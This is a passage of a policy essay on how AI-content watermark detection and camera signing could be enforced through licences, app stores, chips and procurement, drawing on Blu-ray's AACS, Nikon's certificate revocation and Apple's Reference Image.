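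C2PA could in principle copy AACS LA and refuse certificates to phone makers whose products do not also detect AI marks, but it has chosen a much looser arrangement. C2PA's *FAQs* state that anyone may use the specification without joining or paying a licence fee, and that its credentials are "not a form of DRM" (technology that restricts what people do with a file). When C2PA replaced its interim trust list, it stopped adding to the old list on 1 January 2026 but let existing certificates run until they expired. It wanted makers to upgrade "without strict mandates".

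A stricter policy would probably drive some makers away, because a camera without a certificate takes the same photographs. Apple has shown that a large maker can manage without C2PA's trust list. Its Reference Image feature for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, signs photographs with Apple's own signature, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). A small camera maker would find it harder to persuade newspapers and websites to recognise its own signature.

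Makers could find it harder to refuse a licence if newspapers, insurers or courts began to expect trusted signatures. California's requirement for new cameras and phones from 2028 may have the same effect, although a maker might be able to meet it with a signature from outside C2PA's list.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera with a service for signing photographs (Nikon, 2025). Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw in the signing system. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered it, eventually got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

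Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Photographers therefore lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. A camera that already had a certificate could still sign new pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which removed the certificate.

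The revocation also had little effect on the tools people used to check pictures, because by default they didn't look up whether Nikon had revoked a certificate. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

Revocation works better on Blu-ray than in C2PA because a player must process the Media Key Block on a new disc before it can decrypt the film. A tool that checks photographs can ignore revocation and still appear to work. To make revocation equally effective, C2PA would have to require revocation checks in every approved tool and persuade people to use those tools.

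Time stamps solve only part of this problem. An independent service can confirm when a camera signed a picture, so a tool can accept pictures signed before the maker revoked the certificate. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents this as a way to avoid looking up revocations online. Time stamps work well if someone steals a key on a known date, since older pictures remain trustworthy. Nikon's flaw existed from the start, so a time stamp could not separate genuine pictures from false ones.

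Nikon acted within weeks, apparently without a court or licensor forcing it to. A company that sells proof of authenticity loses customers if the proof is worthless, but a maker of Blu-ray players lost none by leaving out the Cinavia detector.

### App stores and Android

Apple and Google decide which apps most people can easily install on their phones. Either company could require photo editors, converters and messaging apps to preserve marks or to check incoming files. Most developers who refused would lose the majority of their customers. The stores already impose conditions on AI apps. Google Play, for example, requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive results. Neither store appears to require apps to detect marks made by other companies.

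App-store rules do not bind phone makers, but Google can bind many of them through the licence for its own apps. Anyone may use the basic Android system for free, but makers need this licence to install the Play Store, YouTube and Google's other apps, and their phones must pass Google's compatibility tests. In 2019 American trade restrictions stopped Huawei from putting these apps on new models, and its phone sales outside China collapsed. Few makers would risk a similar loss of sales to avoid installing a watermark detector.

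This licence meets most of the conditions that helped AACS LA. It comes from one licensor, a limited number of manufacturers need it, and Google already tests their products. Google also has a reason to want detection, because it developed SynthID and encourages other companies to adopt it. But the licence would not cover Apple, which makes its own operating system, or phones for the Chinese market, which usually come without Google's apps.

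### Codec patents, chips and public contracts

A codec is a method of compressing and decompressing sound or video, and almost every phone, camera and television contains several. The owners of patents on the H.264 and H.265 video codecs could try to make watermark detection a licence condition. Many of them have promised standards bodies to license any maker on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and a maker could argue that an unrelated duty breaks that promise. The H.265 patents also belong to many companies, some of which license them through rival pools. A maker could switch to AV1, whose developers charge no royalties. The basic JPEG patents expired long ago, so they could not be used to impose a similar condition for ordinary photographs.

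A few companies supply the main chips for most phones. They could include a circuit that detects marks efficiently, but the phone's software would still have to send each picture to the circuit and show the result. A phone maker could leave the circuit unused. If the chip company made its use a condition of supply, the phone maker could turn to a competitor. Chips have proved more useful for signing. In the Pixel 10, a Google-designed processor and a separate security chip help sign photographs, according to Google (2025). Google needed no licence condition for this because it also makes the phone.

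Governments can set conditions as customers without passing a general law. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard, which helped make the standard common on computers sold to everyone. C2PA now advises government and business buyers to ask sellers to demonstrate that a product attaches credentials by default and preserves them through each stage of the buyer's work. The US Department of Defense already displays credentials on its public media site. A purchasing rule could also require products to detect AI marks, but a company that earns little from public contracts could ignore the rule or sell the government a special version.

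### Open models, foreign makers and converters

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often leave out its watermark. Stability AI's original program for Stable Diffusion added the watermark in a separate step after generating the picture, so a user could delete that step. Developers can build the watermark into the model, as Stable Signature does, but the user still controls the model file and can modify or replace the part that adds it. A licence can forbid this, but the developer cannot see what happens on a private computer or withdraw a copy already downloaded.

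Such licences can still influence businesses. Meta has required companies that build products on its Llama models to display the words "Built with Llama". Companies have reason to obey a condition like that because they want to protect their reputation with customers, and Meta can find the ones that don't comply. Someone who makes a deceptive picture anonymously isn't risking their reputation, and Meta can't easily find them.

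Licences would also be hard to impose on foreign makers. A Blu-ray player built in any country needed AACS LA's keys to play the same discs, whereas a generator on a foreign server needs nothing comparable from an American or European licensor. A court can order companies within its jurisdiction to stop dealing with the generator's operator, but AACS LA's long case against DVDFab shows how slowly that can work. App stores could remove the generator's app, although people might still reach the generator through a web browser.

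A program that only edits or converts files needs no AI model, and people can install it on a computer without using an app store. Makers of professional editors have some reason to cooperate on C2PA metadata, because an approved editor can add its changes to a file's signed history, while an ordinary converter may delete the whole record. Newspapers that want the history can choose software that preserves it.

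Embedded watermarks are harder to preserve, even for a willing company. A converter cannot check whether its compressed file still contains a secret mark without the detector. If the detector is on another company's server, the converter would have to upload every file it produced, and compress the original again at a higher quality whenever the mark had disappeared. A licence could more realistically require converters to use a minimum quality setting known to preserve the common marks.

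### Whether the largest companies are enough

One view is that these gaps matter little if the largest companies take part. Most people use whatever generator is convenient, and only a few companies offer the popular ones. Rijo reports that by May 2026 Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos and 60,000 years of marked audio. OpenAI, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were adopting Google's mark for more of their output. They did so without a licence like AACS LA's, though the approaching European duty may have influenced them. Marks on this scale could prevent many innocent misunderstandings and expose people who deceive carelessly.

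The usual reply is that serious deceivers will use a generator that adds no mark. Someone who wants a false picture of a politician accepting money can use any generator that can draw one. A film pirate doesn't have that choice, because copying a particular film means starting from the studio's version, which contains Cinavia if the studio chose to add it.

Suppose a detector checks 100 genuine pictures and 100 generated ones. If it finds marks in 95 of the generated pictures and none of the genuine ones, 5 of the 105 pictures without a detected mark are generated. A picture in which it finds no mark therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of being generated.

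If four in five of the people behind those 95 pictures switch to a generator that adds no marks, only 19 generated pictures are still marked, and the unmarked group contains 81 generated pictures and 100 genuine ones. The chance that an unmarked picture is generated rises to 45 per cent, only slightly below the 50 per cent chance before anyone checked. A detector that works well on ordinary content can therefore be almost useless for showing that a suspicious picture is genuine.

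Which result is closer to reality depends on how many deceivers would switch to another generator, and no public study appears to have measured this. The experience with Cinavia suggests that many would. In 2012, viewers could avoid its detector by buying a $40 media box, and switching generators may cost nothing.

### Marking generated media or signing real photographs

A Trusted Source Mark on an unencrypted disc is good evidence that the disc is an unauthorised copy, so it makes some sense for a player to refuse it. An AI mark is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because it shows only that someone used an AI tool, perhaps for an advertisement, a joke or a small repair to a family photograph. A phone that finds one can label or block the file, but blocking would stop a great deal of harmless material. Both devices treat unmarked files as ordinary home videos or pictures, so neither system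 stops them.

Another approach is for cameras to sign genuine recordings as they make them. A deceiver wants to remove an AI mark, but someone who wants others to believe a photograph has a reason to keep its signature.

Camera makers have adopted signing without any equivalent of the AACS licence. In May 2026 Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that works with two of its cameras (Canon, 2026). Sony sells photographers an optional plan for still images (Sony, *Camera Authenticity Solution*).

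Apple's system is the most thorough of these, according to Gregory (2026) in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. He has worked on trusted cameras for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Each camera sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. When the owner selects the special mode, the sensor signs the raw picture before any other part of the phone can change it. The phone's security chip then signs details such as the zoom and exposure.

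The result is a "digital negative" that stays on the phone. If the owner wants to use it as proof, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the signatures and confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone. The servers then convert the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it. The owner can edit the normal version of the photograph freely, because anything they remove is still visible in the signed version.

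A signature proves what reached the sensor, so someone could photograph a generated image on a good screen and obtain a genuine signature. Developers raised this objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether it checks for photographs of screens. Sony's system can check whether the subject was three-dimensional.

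A missing signature is also weak evidence that a picture was generated until nearly everyone signs. Suppose a group contains 100 genuine and 100 generated pictures, and cameras signed 5 of the genuine ones. The unsigned pictures then include 95 genuine and 100 generated ones, so a missing signature raises the chance that a picture is generated only from 50 to 51 per cent. If cameras signed 90 of the genuine pictures, the chance would rise to 91 per cent, but people would also be likely to disbelieve the ten genuine pictures from older or cheaper cameras.

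The two methods can work together. Signatures help a photographer or newspaper prove the origin of a particular picture, and AI marks help identify material from generators whose makers cooperate. Neither method can establish the origin of an unsigned, unmarked picture, and such pictures will remain common as long as people use old phones and open models.

### Objections to a detection licence

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to requiring detection through a licence as strong as Google's for the Play Store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser to get the Play Store. A court reduced the fine slightly in 2022 but upheld most of the decision. Requiring phone makers to install a SynthID detector could look like another attempt to extend Google's power from one product to another, and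 AI companies with their own marks would have reason to complain.

Google could answer that the detector protects the public and costs makers nothing. That would be more convincing if an independent body chose the marks, any company could submit one, and Google had to follow the same rules for its own phones. C2PA's open specification avoids much of the problem, but partly because it has no power to compel anyone.

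Labels can also affect free expression, because a government could later order phones to block whatever they now label. As the World Privacy Forum points out, C2PA acknowledges in its own analysis of possible harms that others could use its system for "enforced suppression of speech". A licence could reduce this risk by forbidding phone makers to block or hide marked files and requiring them to let owners turn the labels off. A government could still override these limits by law.

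People might object to the privacy risks, as critics did in 2021 when Apple announced that iPhones would compare pictures with a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. The critics warned that governments could make Apple search for other material, and Apple later dropped the plan. A watermark detector doesn't need to report anything, so a licence could require it to work entirely on the phone and keep no record. Owners would still have to trust the maker to comply, and independent inspections would be one way to check.

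Signing can expose the photographer instead of the viewer. C2PA's core specification leaves out personal identity, though extensions can add it. The World Privacy Forum warns that products may override the privacy guidance. Apple puts the same signature on every Reference Image, so it does not reveal which phone took the picture. InfoQ reports that critics were uneasy about relying on Apple's servers for that anonymity.

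Repair is a smaller problem for detection than for signing, because a detector can be ordinary software. For signing, Apple's servers check that a sensor and phone left the factory together. If an independent shop replaces the camera, the phone may no longer produce accepted Reference Images unless Apple provides a way to register the new part. Oregon has restricted how makers can use software to block replacement parts, and the European Union has adopted rules against techniques that impede repair without good reason. To allow repairs and keep signatures trustworthy, a maker could let the repaired camera work normally and withhold only the signature until someone had verified the new sensor.

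### A phone licence from signature to breach

Suppose Google adds detection to its licence for Android apps in January 2028, and the condition applies to phones made from July 2030. That gives makers about as long to comply as AACS LA did. One maker sells ten million phones a year at an average of $200, for annual revenue of $2 billion. It dislikes the condition but signs, because few people would buy its phones without the Play Store.

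The licence requires each phone to check pictures, video and sound from outside the device when the owner first opens them. If the phone finds an AI mark, it must show a small caption. It must not block the file or report the result to anyone. Google supplies the detector free, and an independent committee decides which companies' marks the detector must recognise.

The engineers soon find that many pictures arrive in messaging apps, which decrypt and display them without putting them in the phone's gallery. The operating system may never receive these pictures as files it can check. The licence binds the phone maker, so Google also has to change its app-store rules to require messaging apps to pass pictures to the detector. Encryption between sender and recipient doesn't prevent the check, because the recipient's phone must decrypt the picture to display it.

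Before the phone goes on sale, an accredited laboratory tests it. Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited audits and a shared testing method for text marks, and a phone licence would need the same. The laboratory wants evidence that the false positive rate f is below one in a million. If the detector makes no errors on n unmarked pictures, the usual standard of confidence requires

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.025

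which gives about 3.7 million pictures. A computer can run that test once for every phone that uses the same detector. The laboratory then tries a smaller set on the finished phone to confirm that the maker installed the detector correctly.

After the launch, each owner opens an average of 50 new pictures a day. With one false positive per million pictures, the ten million phones wrongly caption about 500 genuine pictures a day. Some of these matter a great deal to the people who sent them, so the caption includes a way to dispute it.

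A year later the maker releases a software update for its cheapest model that switches the detector off to save battery power. The phone had passed its test, but no test before sale could have found this breach. Google buys the phone in a shop, installs the update and opens 20 marked pictures, and no captions appear. A working detector that finds 95 per cent of marks would miss all 20 less than once in a trillion trillion tries, so Google can conclude that the detector is off.

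To avoid discovery, a maker might instead weaken the detector so that it found 90 per cent of marks. Google would need a larger test to notice. In a test of 1,000 marked pictures, a good phone should detect about 950 and a weakened one about 900. A pass threshold of 930 would leave well under a 1 per cent chance of failing a good phone or passing a weakened one. Google would have to use new pictures each time, because a dishonest maker could program the phone to recognise the test set, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions tests.

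Google sends the maker a notice with thirty days to correct the breach. The maker can restore the detector through another update, which also repairs the phones it has already sold, a clear advantage over the disc players of 2012. Most makers would probably restore it, since the battery saving is not worth a dispute.

If this maker refuses, Google could penalise it in several ways. It could disable the Play Store on existing phones, but that would punish owners who had done nothing wrong, and AACS LA gave up a similar power for watermark breaches. A fixed payment of $1 million for the design, as in the AACS licence, would come to only ten cents a phone if all the year's phones shared that design. Refusing to approve the maker's next model would threaten much of its $2 billion in sales, and a competition authority would probably ask why a missing caption justified that. A charge of $1 for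 each phone without a working detector would be easier to defend, and would cost the maker up to $10 million a year.
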